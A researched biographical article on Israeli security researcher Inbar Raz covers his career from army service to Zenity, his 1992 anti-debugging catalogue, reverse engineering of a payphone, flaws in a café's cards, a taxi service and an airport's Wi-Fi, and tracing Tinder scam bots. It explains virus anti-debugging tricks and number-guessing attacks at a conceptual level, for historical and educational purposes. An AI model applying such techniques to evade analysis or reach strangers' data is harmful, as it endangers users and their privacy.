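# Inbar Raz: career, from reverse engineering to research on enterprise AI security at Zenity

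## Inbar Raz's career and the sources for it

Inbar Raz is an Israeli security researcher who became VP of Research at Zenity in July 2023. Zenity sells security for AI agents, which are language models connected to data and tools so that they can take actions. It also covers low-code/no-code platforms, which office staff use to build applications and automations from menus with little or no programming. Raz came to this field from reverse engineering, having taken programs and devices apart since his teens.

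That background makes his career relevant to AI security. A company that buys an AI assistant cannot read its inner workings, much like the buyer of any other software. Someone with Raz's training can test the assistant as they would other software, by giving it inputs and watching for behaviour that its owner never meant to allow.

Reverse engineering means working out how a program or device functions by examining the finished product, without its design documents or source code. Buyers usually receive a program as machine instructions, not as the readable source code its programmers wrote. The reverse engineer reads those instructions, watches the program run and infers its design. Often the aim is to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system's design, code or settings that lets someone do what its owner did not intend to allow.

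Someone who finds a vulnerability usually reports it privately to the product's maker and publishes it after there has been time for a fix. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is a compromise between publishing immediately, which would reveal the flaw to attackers, and never publishing, which would leave users at risk and give the maker little reason to act.

### The sources

Most of the dates for Raz's career come from The Org, a website that publishes company staff lists and career summaries. Its summary of Raz has no named author and is probably based on a profile he wrote himself. No other source lists all of his positions with their years.

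Most of the descriptions come from biographies on conference and media sites. Eleven of these, the earliest from March 2013, open in nearly the same words, with the claim that Raz has taught internet security and reverse engineering for almost as long as he has practised them. Most also include the same joke, that he is out of jail only because he chose the right side of the law early in life. *Inbar Raz*, a page from the security training organisation SANS, omits the joke but is otherwise almost unchanged. Conferences usually ask speakers for a biography, so Raz very probably supplied the text. If so, the eleven biographies are a single account, and their agreement on a point does not confirm it. Their closing lines are more useful because someone updated them as Raz changed jobs, though they are not always consistent with each other.

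### The army and Check Point

By his own account, Raz started programming at nine, on a Dragon 64 home computer, and reverse engineering at 14, a year after he got a PC. The fullest account of his early life is in a lecture notice from the Technion (2013), a technical university in Haifa, Israel. He was a key figure in the Israeli bulletin-board scene while at school, and then served in the Tank Corps. He later moved to a technology unit and stayed in the army until he was 36.

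The Org lists Raz's career as starting in 2006, when he was a section leader in an elite unit of Israeli military intelligence. He must have started earlier, because the same summary dates his computer science degree from the Academic College of Tel Aviv-Yaffo to 1998 to 2002, and according to the Technion he took that degree while in the army. The 2006 date more likely marks a new post. What the section worked on is not public.

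In 2011 Raz joined Check Point Software Technologies, an Israeli company best known for its firewalls. The Org gives his title as Malware and Vulnerability Research Manager and credits him with building and running the research group. He drew up its strategic plan, recruited its staff and took it into new fields. Reverse engineering is the basic skill in both malware research, which means taking hostile programs apart to learn what they do and how to detect them, and vulnerability research, which means looking for flaws in legitimate products.

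His title at Check Point is less certain than his duties. In the heading of the Technion notice he is "Security Architect at Check Point", a title that normally belongs to someone who designs protections. According to the biography below it, however, he had been running malware research since late 2011. He may have been a security architect in title while running the research, or the organisers may have used an old title.

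Check Point's Malware and Vulnerability Research Group certainly existed. In March 2015 the company announced that the group had found a remote code execution vulnerability in the antivirus program BitDefender, which let an attacker run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. The announcement did not name Raz. Check Point did sometimes credit individuals: in November 2014 it credited its researcher Roi Paz with finding a critical vulnerability in a WordPress plug-in. When Check Point (2014) announced its speakers for Black Hat and DEF CON, two large hacker conferences in Las Vegas, it named Tomer Teller, Kellman Meghu and Shahar Tal.

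Raz did not write or act as spokesperson for any of these announcements. As manager he may have picked targets or done some of the analysis, but there is no evidence of it, and the BitDefender finding is the group's. He may not have been there when it was announced.

The sources disagree about when Raz left Check Point. The Org dates his move to PerimeterX, a company that protected websites against bots, to 2015. A later biography in InfoconDB's *Inbar Raz*, a page in a database of hacker conference talks, lists three years at Check Point and two at PerimeterX. Three years from late 2011 would end in late 2014, which fits a move in early 2015. But Chaos Computer Club's *Inbar Raz*, a speaker page for the German hacker association's December 2015 congress, still describes him as running research at Check Point.

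If that page was current, Raz spent four years at Check Point, and two years at PerimeterX would then take him almost exactly to 2018, when his next job began. If it was out of date, the three-year figure is still right and there is a gap before 2018. Speakers often reuse old biographies, so the second reading is somewhat more likely.

### A paper on publishing about attackers

The congress page accompanied a talk that Raz gave on December 27, 2015 with Gadi Evron, of the Israeli security company Cymmetria, about what happens after a security company exposes a group of attackers. They developed the talk into a paper for the 2016 conference of Virus Bulletin, a publication on malware. The paper gives Raz's affiliation as PerimeterX.

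Their subject was the APT report. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and well-funded group, often working for a state, that breaks into a network and stays there. Such reports became common after the security company Mandiant published one in 2013 on a group it called APT1. A typical report describes the group's tools and methods so that other potential victims can recognise them.

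Evron and Raz (2016), in *APT reports and OPSEC evolution*, argued that attackers also benefit from these reports. OPSEC (operational security) is the practice of not giving oneself away. A report shows the group which of its habits led to its discovery, so the group can drop them. Grooten (2017), in *VB2016 paper*, compared the reports to free quality assurance for the attackers and noted that they also serve as publicity for the companies that publish them. Evron and Raz went further, arguing that attackers were evolving faster than defenders.

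According to the Chaos Computer Club's (2015) description of the talk, they proposed studying how groups behave after exposure, including how long a group takes to shut down an operation once a report is out and what it does when code that took years to write suddenly becomes public. They also warned that analysts often misuse the geographical spread of victims in attribution, the process of working out who is behind an attack.

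The mechanism is plausible, and a quick shutdown after a report is good evidence that the group read it. It is much harder to establish whether attackers gain more than defenders, because a group that changes its tools might have changed them anyway, and the attacks that a report prevents can't be counted. Coordinated disclosure responds to a similar worry about what publication reveals, but it doesn't help here. A software maker can fix a flaw before the public hears of it, but an APT report can hardly reach the defenders who need it without also reaching the attackers.

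### PerimeterX, Argus and Hunters

At PerimeterX, Raz worked on telling human visitors to a website from bots, programs that act on a site or app as if they were human users. According to The Org, he first built the research group, recruiting web security researchers and analysts, developing their methods and influencing the product. The Org also reports that he later moved to public speaking, blog posts and the company's reputation. *Inbar Raz*, his author page on the security news site Dark Reading, gives his title as Principal Researcher and describes his work at PerimeterX as "researching and educating the public on automated attacks on websites", which sounds like the later role. He studied dating-app bots during his time at the company.

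For 2018, The Org lists a consultancy at Cyberwrite and a place in a programme of the venture capital firm YL Ventures, in which Israeli entrepreneurs and experts advised the firm's portfolio companies. Raz's main employer was apparently Argus Cyber Security, which protects vehicles against hacking. Raz worked there as a security architect, first for aviation and then for cars, and contributed to security strategy in both fields. The job was to plan defences, a change from running a research team. InfoconDB's biography, which dates from this period, mentions only the automotive work.

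In the same year Raz founded his own company, Unarmed Security, and became its chief executive. The Org's entry doesn't mention the company's clients or products and gives no closing date.

He returned to managing research in 2021 as VP of Research at Hunters, which sells software for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. The Org's account of his role there is mostly promotional language about transforming security operations. Fundación Bankinter's *Inbar Raz*, a page from the Spanish bank's innovation foundation, confirms his title but not his duties. It also credits him with "more than 30 years" of experience, while the biographies from his next job, at Zenity, say "close to 30 years". Because the later biographies give the lower figure, these numbers can't be used to date his career.

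### Zenity and the present post

Raz joined Zenity in July 2023, according to The Org. The company's business, or at least its description of it, was different then. BSidesTLV's *Inbar Raz*, an undated page from a Tel Aviv security conference, describes Zenity as a platform for "securing and monitoring Low-Code/No-Code development", with no mention of AI. SC Media's *When Public Payphones Become Smart Phones*, a podcast page online by December 2024, lists AI agents and copilots (assistants built into office software) first and low-code last. The speaker list Microsoft published for BlueHat IL, its security conference in Israel, uses the same order.

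Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) fits this sequence, reporting that Zenity's founders started the company well before the generative AI boom and that its product became relevant to AI agents over time. Raz therefore seems to have moved into AI security within one job, as the platforms that Zenity protected added language models.

The latest dated biography that gives Raz's job title is *Inbar Raz* (2025), from WHY2025, a Dutch hacker camp. He spoke there in August 2025, as VP of Research at Zenity, about attacks on enterprise AI assistants. Two months later, the speaker page *Inbar Raz* from hack.lu, a Luxembourg conference, used the same text but omitted the sentence about Zenity.

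That could mean he had left Zenity, or it could equally reflect the topic, since his talk in Luxembourg was about an old payphone and was unrelated to Zenity's business. But the topic does not fully explain it, because he had discussed payphones on the SC Media podcast under his Zenity title.

Raz was probably still VP of Research at Zenity in mid-2026. *Inbar Raz*, his author page on the Zenity Labs research site, gives him that title in a copy saved in June 2026. This is the best evidence that he stayed, because it comes from his employer and was saved eight months after the Luxembourg talk. It is not conclusive, because the page is undated and companies often keep author pages up after people leave, since their articles still need a byline.

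On December 3, 2026, F5, a Seattle company whose products manage and filter traffic to applications, announced that it would buy Zenity. In *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, Otto (2026) reported that Zenity Labs had more than 30 threat researchers, but did not mention Raz. Globes reported a price of $900 million. F5 expects to complete the purchase between January and March 2027 if regulators approve.

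## Reverse engineering: the 1992 article, lectures and payphones

Raz was writing about reverse engineering almost twenty years before he joined Check Point. In 1992, when he was about 17, he posted a guide to making programs hard to reverse engineer on FidoNet, a network of hobbyist bulletin boards. These were computers that people dialled into by modem to leave messages and swap files. The boards passed messages to one another over the telephone, so a post from Israel could reach readers in other countries.

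The second release of *Anti Debugging Tricks* (Raz, 1992) described twelve techniques, with a few lines of code for each. Raz wrote that most such tricks appeared in viruses, and many of the others in software protection, where they hindered people trying to remove a program's copy protection. The virus writers' magazine 40Hex reprinted this release on December 31, 1992. A contributor called Hawkmoon had found it among posts copied from a FidoNet discussion of Intel processors, so Raz may not have known about the reprint.

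The article was a catalogue, and Raz did not claim to have invented its contents. He thanked Eden Shochat and Yossi Gottlieb for helping him assemble the list. The three may have known each other through FidoNet, where Shochat's address was 2:401/100, Raz's was 2:401/100.1 and Gottlieb's was 2:401/100.3. The number after the dot marked a user attached to a board, so Raz and Gottlieb apparently both connected through Shochat's board.

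### How the tricks worked

A debugger runs a program step by step so that the user can inspect its instructions and memory. Stepping through a whole program would take too long, so the user sets a breakpoint, which stops the program at a chosen instruction and hands control to the debugger.

On the PCs of 1992, stepping and breakpoints relied on interrupts, signals that make the processor leave a program and run another routine. The processor looked up the address of that routine in a table at the start of memory. Interrupt 1 handled single steps and interrupt 3 handled breakpoints, so a debugger put the addresses of its own routines in those two entries. But under DOS, the usual operating system of the time, any program could overwrite the table.

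Raz divided the tricks into two classes. One was preventive actions, his term for steps a program takes to stop anyone from tracing it. For example, a program can put zeros in the entry for interrupt 3, so that a breakpoint no longer leads to the debugger. It can also switch off the keyboard so that the user can't interrupt it, or check the processor's trace flag, which is on while a debugger is single-stepping.

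Raz called another of these "a really nasty trick". The program copies the address of DOS's main service routine into the entry for interrupt 1, then calls interrupt 1 whenever it needs DOS. This overwrites the debugger's entry, and the debugger can't simply restore it because the program now depends on the new one. The analyst has to find each of these calls and change it by hand.

The other class was self-modifying code, which changes its own instructions as it runs. To set a breakpoint, a debugger saves the first byte of the chosen instruction and replaces it with CCh, the instruction that triggers interrupt 3. (The "h" means that the number is hexadecimal, a notation that writes any byte as two digits.) If the program overwrites the CCh before reaching it, the breakpoint disappears.

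Raz took his main example from a real virus called Haifa and kept it in release 5 of *Anti Debugging Tricks*. The virus stored 2,417 bytes of its code in encrypted form. A short loop at the start decrypted them one at a time by combining each with the key 97h using XOR, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. To read the decrypted code, an analyst would naturally set a breakpoint on the first instruction after the loop, where the stored byte was 07h.

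| | Without a breakpoint | With a breakpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Byte in memory | 07h (0000 0111) | CCh (1100 1100) |
| Key | 97h (1001 0111) | 97h (1001 0111) |
| Byte after XOR | 90h (1001 0000) | 5Bh (0101 1011) |
| What the processor does | Nothing, and moves on | Takes a value off the stack, the program's store of temporary data |

The loop cannot distinguish a breakpoint from encrypted code, so it applies the decryption to the CCh as well. The result, 5Bh, is an ordinary instruction. The processor executes it and continues, and the debugger never regains control. The missing stack value may crash the virus later, but by then the analyst has lost track of it.

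An analyst can get around this version because the loop decrypts the byte at the breakpoint first. The analyst can step through one pass and then set the breakpoint, and nothing will change it again. Raz advised decrypting from the end backwards, which keeps the first instruction encrypted until the last pass.

### Forrest's reply and Raz's correction

On January 24, 1993, another programmer answered the article almost point by point in *Anti-Anti Debugging Tricks* (Forrest, 1993). Forrest argued that most of the techniques worked only against old debuggers. Newer ones such as Soft-ICE used the processor's protected mode, in which the hardware can keep one program out of another's memory, and had their own interrupt tables, which the program under study could not reach. A program that tried to reach them would crash, and would also crash for ordinary users running Windows or OS/2. Forrest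 compared blocking only the older debuggers to locking the back door and leaving the front door open.

Forrest's answer to the Haifa example was to use hardware breakpoints. Intel's processors from the 386 onwards can hold a few addresses in special registers and stop when the program reaches one of them. The debugger writes nothing into the program, so the decryption loop has nothing to corrupt.

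Forrest's reply was strong, though some of it attacked claims Raz had not made. Raz had recommended the trace-flag check only against "real mode" debuggers, the older kind, and had limited another trick to Turbo Debugger and similar tools. On those points they were disagreeing about which debugger a determined analyst would use, and Forrest was surely right that it would be a good one. They also disagreed about one fact. Raz wrote that a deliberate division by zero would make TD386, a version of Turbo Debugger, abort the program, but Forrest saw little effect and asked whether Raz had tried it. Neither gave a version number, so they may have been using different versions.

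Forrest called only one technique effective, the "running line", which Raz credited to Serge Pachkovsky, another FidoNet user. The program turns on the trace flag itself and puts its own routine in the entry for interrupt 1. After each instruction, the processor runs that routine, which scrambles the instruction just finished and unscrambles the next, so only one instruction is readable at a time. A debugger can't easily step through the code because it needs the same flag and interrupt.

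According to Forrest, this defeated every debugger he tried except Soft-ICE, and even in Soft-ICE he had to write macros (short recorded sequences of commands) to keep turning the flag back on. He also had to repair the published code, which did not handle instructions longer than one byte well. In the listing, the routine changes exactly one byte behind and one byte ahead, which explains the problem. Raz had printed the code with a warning that it was over-simplified.

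The running line replaced an example that did not work. Processors fetch instructions from memory slightly before they need them. In the earlier releases, Raz tried to use this by having a program overwrite its next instruction with a decoy. In a normal run, the processor would already have fetched the real instruction and would run it. Under a debugger, which pauses after each step, it would fetch the decoy instead.

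Pachkovsky pointed out that the code failed, and in release 5 Raz apologised for "a false example" that would not work under any circumstances. The listing in 40Hex has at least one clear mistake. It writes the decoy twice and never restores the real instruction, so at most the first of the loop's 629 passes could have worked as intended. Raz evidently hadn't tested it properly, so Forrest's question about TD386 seems fair. Raz corrected the error in print and named Pachkovsky as the person who found it.

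Some of the catalogue aged quickly. Check Point's *About anti-debug tricks*, an online encyclopedia from Raz's former employer, leaves out techniques aimed at Soft-ICE as obsolete. Raz's technique against breakpoints that depend on CCh lasted longer. When a debugger "steps over" a subroutine, it lets the subroutine run to the end and stops at the instruction after it, which it has marked with CCh. Raz had shown that a program could escape if the subroutine overwrote the marked instruction. Virus Bulletin's *Anti-unpacker tricks* described the same weakness in debuggers in 2010.

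Forrest's main point also remains true, since the best defence is still to put the debugger where the program can't interfere with it. Ruytenberg and Karvandi wrote in *Countering Anti-Debugging Techniques* (2025) that ordinary debuggers can leave traces that malware detects. Analysts therefore often prefer debuggers built on a hypervisor, software that runs underneath the operating system.

### Lectures and the early Israeli scene

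The 1992 article gives some support to the claim in Raz's biographies that he has taught for many years, because it is a tutorial he wrote only three or four years after he began reverse engineering. The biographies list no courses or places where he taught in those years, so the claim that he taught continuously depends on his word.

On March 19, 2013, Raz gave a one-off guest lecture for a general audience at the Technion's computer science faculty on "the Fascinating World of Reverse Engineering". According to the abstract, reverse engineering applies to phones and washing machines as well as programs, and can help someone improve a device, steal its maker's trade secrets or break its protections. By 2017, he was also lecturing regularly on ethical hacking and coordinated disclosure, according to his DEF CON biography.

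That year Raz and Shochat, whose FidoNet board he had apparently used as a teenager, gave a 45-minute talk at DEF CON on the scene they had grown up in. Shochat had since founded the face-recognition company face.com, which Facebook bought, and become a partner in a venture capital fund. In *From "One Country - One Floppy" to "Startup Nation"*, Raz and Shochat (2017) argued that the late 1980s and early 1990s did much to form Israel's technology industry. International calls and internet access were extremely expensive, the national phone company was behind the times, and nobody enforced the law against hacking. Dozens of teenagers taught themselves to reverse engineer and to break copy protection. Some also learned phreaking (manipulating the telephone network) and carding (payment card fraud).

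According to the biography for the talk, the first thing Raz tried to take apart was his grandfather's ECG machine, using a screwdriver, pliers and wire cutters. He later went from an Amstrad PC1512 to FidoNet, the academic network Bitnet and X.25, a standard for data networks that large organisations used before the internet was common.

The talk is a valuable first-hand account of the scene, and the matching addresses in the 1992 article confirm that both speakers were there. The larger claim about the industry is harder to judge. The abstract lists Check Point, Waze, Wix, Mobileye and Viber as products of the period but does not trace their founders to the bulletin boards. People who were in a scene also tend to remember the members who did well. Raz spent many years in army technology units between his time on the bulletin boards and his first known job in industry, and the army may have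 mattered as much as FidoNet.

The Technion and DEF CON biographies both call him a key figure in that scene, but neither says what he ran or founded. They also don't mention any later work organising conferences or courses.

### The Telecard payphone

Raz's best-documented hardware reverse engineering project was an Israeli Telecard payphone, which he took on with no client and no obvious use in mind. The payphones entered service in 1990 and numbered 27,000 at their peak, according to *Reversing a Pay Phone for Fun but No Profit* (2025), the abstract of his hack.lu talk in Luxembourg. They could diagnose and report their own faults. Raz wanted to know how they worked and how far he could get with one, from opening the case to running his own code.

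He organized the talk around MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods by purpose, such as reconnaissance or initial access. He used this structure to show that a hobby project goes through much the same stages as breaking into a network.

Raz's slides, *Reversing a Payphone for Fun but no Profit*, begin with a search for manuals. He then bought a second-hand payphone. It was locked, and a fellow researcher, Gabriel Cirlig, helped him learn to pick the lock. Inside he found a card reader, a small screen, a backup battery and a motherboard that Hackaday's *Unexpectedly Interesting Payphone Gives Up Its Secrets* (2024) compared to a PC's. The manufacturer was IMI, Israel Military Industries, which Raz had not expected.

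The phone's firmware, the program built into the device, was stored on a 32-kilobyte memory chip that was easy to identify and copy. Raz searched the copy for readable text and found the names of two of the firmware's authors, but his attempts to follow up on them apparently failed.

He also collected more phones. The old payphones were disappearing from the streets, and Israel Hayom's *Israeli telecom giant to convert payphones into defibrillator stations* (2020) reported that the phone company Bezeq was planning to convert some of its remaining booths. Raz came across a place where people were dumping old payphones. Most were still bolted to their poles, with the bolts inside the locked case, and picking the locks was no longer practical. He still took home twelve more, some only after a struggle.

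Reading the firmware was much harder than copying it. Reverse engineers turn machine code into readable instructions with a disassembler, which must support the processor's instruction set. The payphone used a CDP1806, a successor to the 1802, which RCA introduced in 1976, and Raz could not find a suitable disassembler. The processor was also unusual because any of its 16 general-purpose registers (small stores inside the chip) can serve as the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. Programs pass data to a subroutine by placing it directly after the call, where a disassembler would normally treat it as code.

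Raz therefore extended a disassembler to read it. He chose Ghidra partly because it is free and partly because a new processor can be defined in a set of text files. Its commercial rival, IDA Pro, would have required more programming, and he didn't own a recent version. He read the manuals, listed every instruction, and used Ghidra's existing definition of another processor, the MSP430, as a model. Hackaday singled this out as useful to anyone else working with the 1806.

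The Hebrew text needed decoding too. Computers of the period usually numbered the Hebrew letters from 80h or E0h, but the payphone started at A0h. Another friend, Tomer Zait, helped Raz work out the encoding.

Raz then got the phone to start by feeding five volts into the terminal for its backup battery. The screen displayed a Hebrew error message meaning that the phone was out of service. He could now find the message in the firmware, but thirteen places in the code led to it. He could not tell from the code which one was responsible, because he had not yet worked out how the processor communicated with the rest of the hardware, an omission he later called a mistake.

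He first tried to find the cause by recording the electrical signals on the lines that carry memory addresses. The seven seconds of data he recorded did not contain what he was looking for. He may have connected to the wrong lines or recorded at the wrong moment, and he never found out which.

The second attempt worked. According to the hack.lu slides, Raz changed the firmware so that each of the thirteen places stored its own address before going on to the error routine. He then rewrote the routine to show that address on the screen. He had to find unused memory for the extra code, as well as registers he could safely borrow, and he reused a routine already in the firmware to convert the address to text. The original message was in read-only memory, so he stored the new one, written in English, elsewhere.

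In effect he had built a crude debugger. He overwrote instructions to find out where the program was executing, as a debugger does with CCh. According to Hackaday, this let him see which routines ran under different error conditions.

Raz also tested the screen with a modern controller and considered replacing the motherboard, but the work stopped when the pandemic arrived in 2020 and he became busy with his job. That job involved the manuals for the Boeing 787 and was presumably his aviation work at Argus. He returned to the project only after describing it to another researcher, Nicole Fishbein, at the Ekoparty security conference in November 2024. She asked for photographs, and he wrote a blog post in Hebrew instead.

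Hackaday summarised the post on December 11, and Raz discussed the phones on the SC Media podcast released eight days later. In 2025 he gave talks on them at BlueHat IL and hack.lu. All of these accounts come from Raz, but the slides describe his failures as well as his successes. They give enough detail for someone with the same phone to repeat much of the work.

As the slides describe it, every step of Raz's payphone work needed an open case and direct access to the electronics, and he did not demonstrate a way to make free calls or forge a card. The podcast's description, which advertised an explanation of how attackers could target "smart" payphones, overstates those findings. Much of the firmware was still unread in October 2025. As possible next steps, Raz listed continuing with the firmware, perhaps with other people's help, and getting a phone to communicate with the phone company's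 central system.

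## Testing everyday services and tracing dating-app bots

At the 2018 Security Analyst Summit, a conference run by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, Raz presented flaws in a café chain's loyalty cards, a taxi service's website and an airport's Wi-Fi. Finding them took far less effort than the payphone had, and he didn't have to open any equipment or read any machine code. He used each service much as a customer would and noticed when it allowed something it should have blocked.

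### A café, a taxi service and an airport

The café chain's customers paid with a prepaid card and could check its balance by entering the card number on the chain's website. According to Kaspersky's *Small hacks* (2018), the site accepted any card number and set no limit on the number of queries. Raz spent half an hour writing a small program that tried many numbers and found several cards with plenty of money on them. The card's magnetic stripe held the number unencrypted, so a forger could make one card pass for another.

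To prove this without spending anyone else's money, Raz bought a second card, topped it up and wrote its number onto the first. The café accepted the altered card. A cashier could have noticed that the number printed on the card didn't match the receipt, but Kaspersky thought that unlikely in practice.

The taxi service let customers follow an online booking by entering their phone number, and it had no protection against guessing either. Raz wrote another small program to try phone numbers and got a map of the addresses from recent orders. Kaspersky compared this with accusations that Uber employees had used the company's app to track well-known passengers, though at this taxi service an outsider could do the same.

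Both companies had treated an identifier as a password. A system uses a card number or phone number to look up an account, but other people may know or guess the number, so it can't prove who is asking. Limiting queries would have slowed Raz's programs, but asking for something only the customer has, such as a PIN, would be a better remedy. Encrypting the number on the stripe would have stopped a forger from writing in a number found online, but not from copying the whole stripe of a stolen card.

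In the business lounge of an Eastern European airport, Raz opened the Wi-Fi router's settings page, which was at the standard address and did not ask him to log in. The settings showed him that this was the airport's main router, with dispatch and security systems connected to it. Anyone in the lounge with a laptop or phone could have disabled those systems. An administrator password would have prevented this, but visitors should not have been able to reach the page at all. Raz encountered insecure default settings again in his later work at Zenity on Microsoft's AI products.

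All three accounts come from Raz through Kaspersky, the conference's host. Kaspersky did not name the companies, so outsiders can't check the details. The flaws are very ordinary, which makes the accounts easy to believe.

It is harder to say whether Raz stayed within proper limits. He used only his own two cards in the payment test, but the balance queries covered strangers' cards, and the map showed where strangers had ordered taxis. He could have proved the taxi flaw with a few bookings of his own. Kaspersky praised him for disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly, but did not report whether he had told these three companies or they had fixed anything.

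### Following the bots

Before he traced bots on dating apps, Raz looked for patterns in people's photos, poses and language on Tinder, according to his abstract for DefCamp, a Romanian security conference. The app shows users pictures of people nearby, and two users who like each other's profiles become a match and can chat. Raz built a profile using published advice on which photos attract the most matches, such as a picture with an animal or one taken by a professional photographer.

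Kaspersky's *Booby trapped app* (2017) gives the fullest account of what followed. Raz went to Copenhagen to speak at a conference and had eight matches within an hour of turning on the app (seven, according to his abstract). One sent him a message in Danish ending in a link. More matches and messages arrived, and the messages were almost identical, differing only in the last four characters of the link. Those characters may have let the sender identify which profile or recipient a click came from.

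Kaspersky's post dates the trip to about a year before April 2017, but 2015 is more likely, because the post links its mention of a later stop, the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg, to Kaspersky's coverage of the December 2015 congress, where Raz spoke. He was probably already at PerimeterX by then, since he ran research at Check Point only until late 2014, according to his DefCamp biography.

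He then compared the profiles of his 57 matches, which listed only 29 places of education, 26 workplaces and 11 professions between them. Most claimed to be models. All but one had studied in Denmark, yet almost all gave a workplace in the United Kingdom, usually in London. Dozens of models with Danish educations and London jobs are unlikely to all be looking for dates in Copenhagen. This combination is much stronger evidence of bots than the shared schools, since people in one city often attend the same few. Most likely, a program filled in the profiles from short lists.

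The bots used partly stolen identities. Some profiles linked to Facebook and Instagram accounts whose names and pictures did not match those on Tinder. PerimeterX later contacted a woman whose photos a bot operator had used, and she got them taken down.

Some months after Copenhagen, Raz went to a conference in Denver and again got mostly fake matches. Some of these bots chatted before sending a link. Raz asked them complicated questions to see how well they could respond, but they kept to a fixed script. This time he followed the links. Each led through a series of websites to a page that advertised nude photos and carried a notice that it was not a dating site. In Hamburg, one match had a link in its profile to a similar site.

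On Raz's next trip, to Austin, a bot invited him to continue on Skype. Its account name was a word with the last letter repeated, followed by three digits. The bot in Denver had used a name of the same form, which gave him a connection between the two cities. Raz set up a disposable Skype account and went through another scripted chat, which ended with a request to join a photo-sharing site that required a credit card number.

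Raz then looked up the numerical IP address of the server hosting a website that the early bots had sent him to. One server can host many sites, and he found 61 domain names associated with that address, many of them referring to sex or Tinder. Anyone who registers a domain has to give contact details but can usually keep them out of the public record, as most of these owners had done. A few records showed a name, a phone number, an email address and a street address in Marseille.

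The personal details were false, but the same email address kept appearing. Raz used Scamadviser, a website that rates how safe other sites are to buy from, to connect that email address to bot campaigns in cities on different continents. The owner used several names and phone numbers, but the street addresses were always in Marseille. Raz never found out who the owner was.

The email address is better evidence than the shared server, since hosting companies often put unrelated customers on one machine. But it does not quite prove that one person ran all the campaigns, because someone who registered domains for several scammers would leave the same evidence. The matching Skype names make a single operation more likely, at least for Denver and Austin.

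Raz also looked at OkCupid, another dating service, and found cruder bots and amateurish websites. Their operator was also careless. Raz found an email address, then a name, and finally the man's real Facebook account, with a photo of him holding stacks of cash. Kaspersky did not explain how each step led to the next or mention any report to the police. The two operators differed in their operational security, the subject of the paper Raz wrote with Gadi Evron in the same period.

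Other sources describe the same kind of fraud. Help Net Security's *Victims of Tinder safe dating scam can lose a lot of money* (2016) reported that Tinder bots were asking users to "verify" their accounts, which could cost them more than $100 a month. In CBS News' *That dating app profile you're swiping on may not actually be human*, the dating consultant Steve Dean described fake matches that sent links to scam and live webcam sites.

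### The 70% figure

Kaspersky opened its post with the claim that 70% of men clicked on links the bots sent, then restated this as two out of three, or about 67%. PerimeterX repeated the 70% figure on July 24, 2017, in Dark Reading's *Bots Make Lousy Dates, But Not Cheap Ones*. Raz very probably wrote that article, because it is in the first person, the writer's experience on Tinder matches his, and he had an author page on the site.

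The article attributes the figure to PerimeterX's research on "top dating sites". Neither it nor Kaspersky's post gives the number of men or messages, or explains how anyone counted the clicks. Class Central's outline of Raz's 29-minute talk on the bots, *Do Tinder Bots Dream of Electric Toys?*, has headings for most stages of the inquiry but none for click rates. PerimeterX does not seem to have published a sample or method.

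It is also hard to see how the inquiry could have produced such a number. Receiving the bots' messages gave Raz no information about what other men did with theirs. The owners of the linked websites could count visits, and some link-shortening services show how often people have opened a link. But calculating a percentage also requires knowing how many men received the link, and a simple count of visits may include repeat clicks and automatic security scans. PerimeterX could have sent harmless links from its own fake profiles, but it did not report doing so.

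Researchers outside the company had studied Tinder and explained their methods. In *A First Look at User Activity on Tinder*, Tyson, Perta and colleagues (2016) compared how men and women behaved, using profiles they had prepared themselves. Because they explained where their data came from, readers can judge how far to trust it.

PerimeterX had a commercial interest in a high figure because it sold protection against bots. The day after the Dark Reading article came out, Hackett (2017), in *Fake News Fighter Raises $23 Million to Battle Bots*, reported on the company's new funding and its "bot defender" product, which tracked visitors' behaviour to decide whether they were human. The Dark Reading article ends by recommending behaviour-based protection to dating sites. The 70% figure may still be correct, but without a stated method it is only a company's claim about the size of the problem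 its product addresses.

Dating bots could be profitable at a far lower rate than the one the article gave to explain their profits. Sending another scripted message costs almost nothing, so a few paying victims among thousands of recipients may be enough.

PerimeterX and Kaspersky also differed on how hard the bots were to spot. Kaspersky told readers that bots were reasonably easy to tell from people, and suggested changing the subject to see whether a match could follow. According to the Dark Reading article, people are poor at catching bot profiles and the newer bots can evade older security tools, which gives readers more reason to buy a security product. The bots Raz met in Denver support Kaspersky's view, since they could not answer his questions. Kaspersky's advice is now dated, because a language model can easily follow a change of subject. Scientific American's *So You Fell for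 a Robot* describes people using AI to write their side of dating-app chats.

### Fear, disclosure and software quality

In 2017, before that year's DefCamp conference, its organisers published *INTERVIEW with Inbar Raz*, in which Raz called FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) "a sales promoter, not an educational tool". He thought that scaring people only made them hostile and sceptical, and that anyone who wanted to change their habits had to explain the risk and give them ways to deal with it.

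The Dark Reading article explains how the scam works, but it also uses an alarming, unsupported number to lead up to recommending the kind of product its author's employer sold. Kaspersky's post uses the same number but follows it with practical advice, such as not clicking on links from strangers.

Raz also complained that the media portray all hackers as bad and treat legitimate vulnerability research as a crime. In his view, ethical researchers force companies to fix their products and sometimes expose negligence. He wanted more coordinated disclosure and more bug bounties, payments companies offer to people who report flaws.

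Raz was less enthusiastic about the security industry's effect. He told DefCamp that attackers have the initiative and that most new defensive products are "just another solution to another problem". He thought the underlying problem was that companies kept releasing vulnerable products, and that things would change if people worked on making software better instead of looking for ways to abuse it. Another speaker DefCamp interviewed held a similar view, that security is one aspect of software quality and that the growing complexity of software is a reason to write it better.

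This view is consistent with spending much of his career looking for flaws if finding them is a way of making companies care about quality. The café and taxi cases illustrate his point, because Raz would have found nothing if the developers had considered automated guessing. He told DefCamp that ordinary users make the same mistake with passwords, imagining a person guessing rather than a computer that can make millions of attempts a minute.

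When DefCamp asked how the public could push companies to do better, Raz said customers should leave careless suppliers, which he called the only incentive. He added that suing reckless companies might also help. Both remedies depend on someone publishing the flaws, because customers otherwise wouldn't know about them.

The best argument against publishing security flaws is that attackers can read about them too, and exploit them until people install the fix. Coordinated disclosure only partly solves this, because many users update late or never, and attackers can use the published description against them. Even a fix released without explanation can reveal the flaw, since a reverse engineer can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

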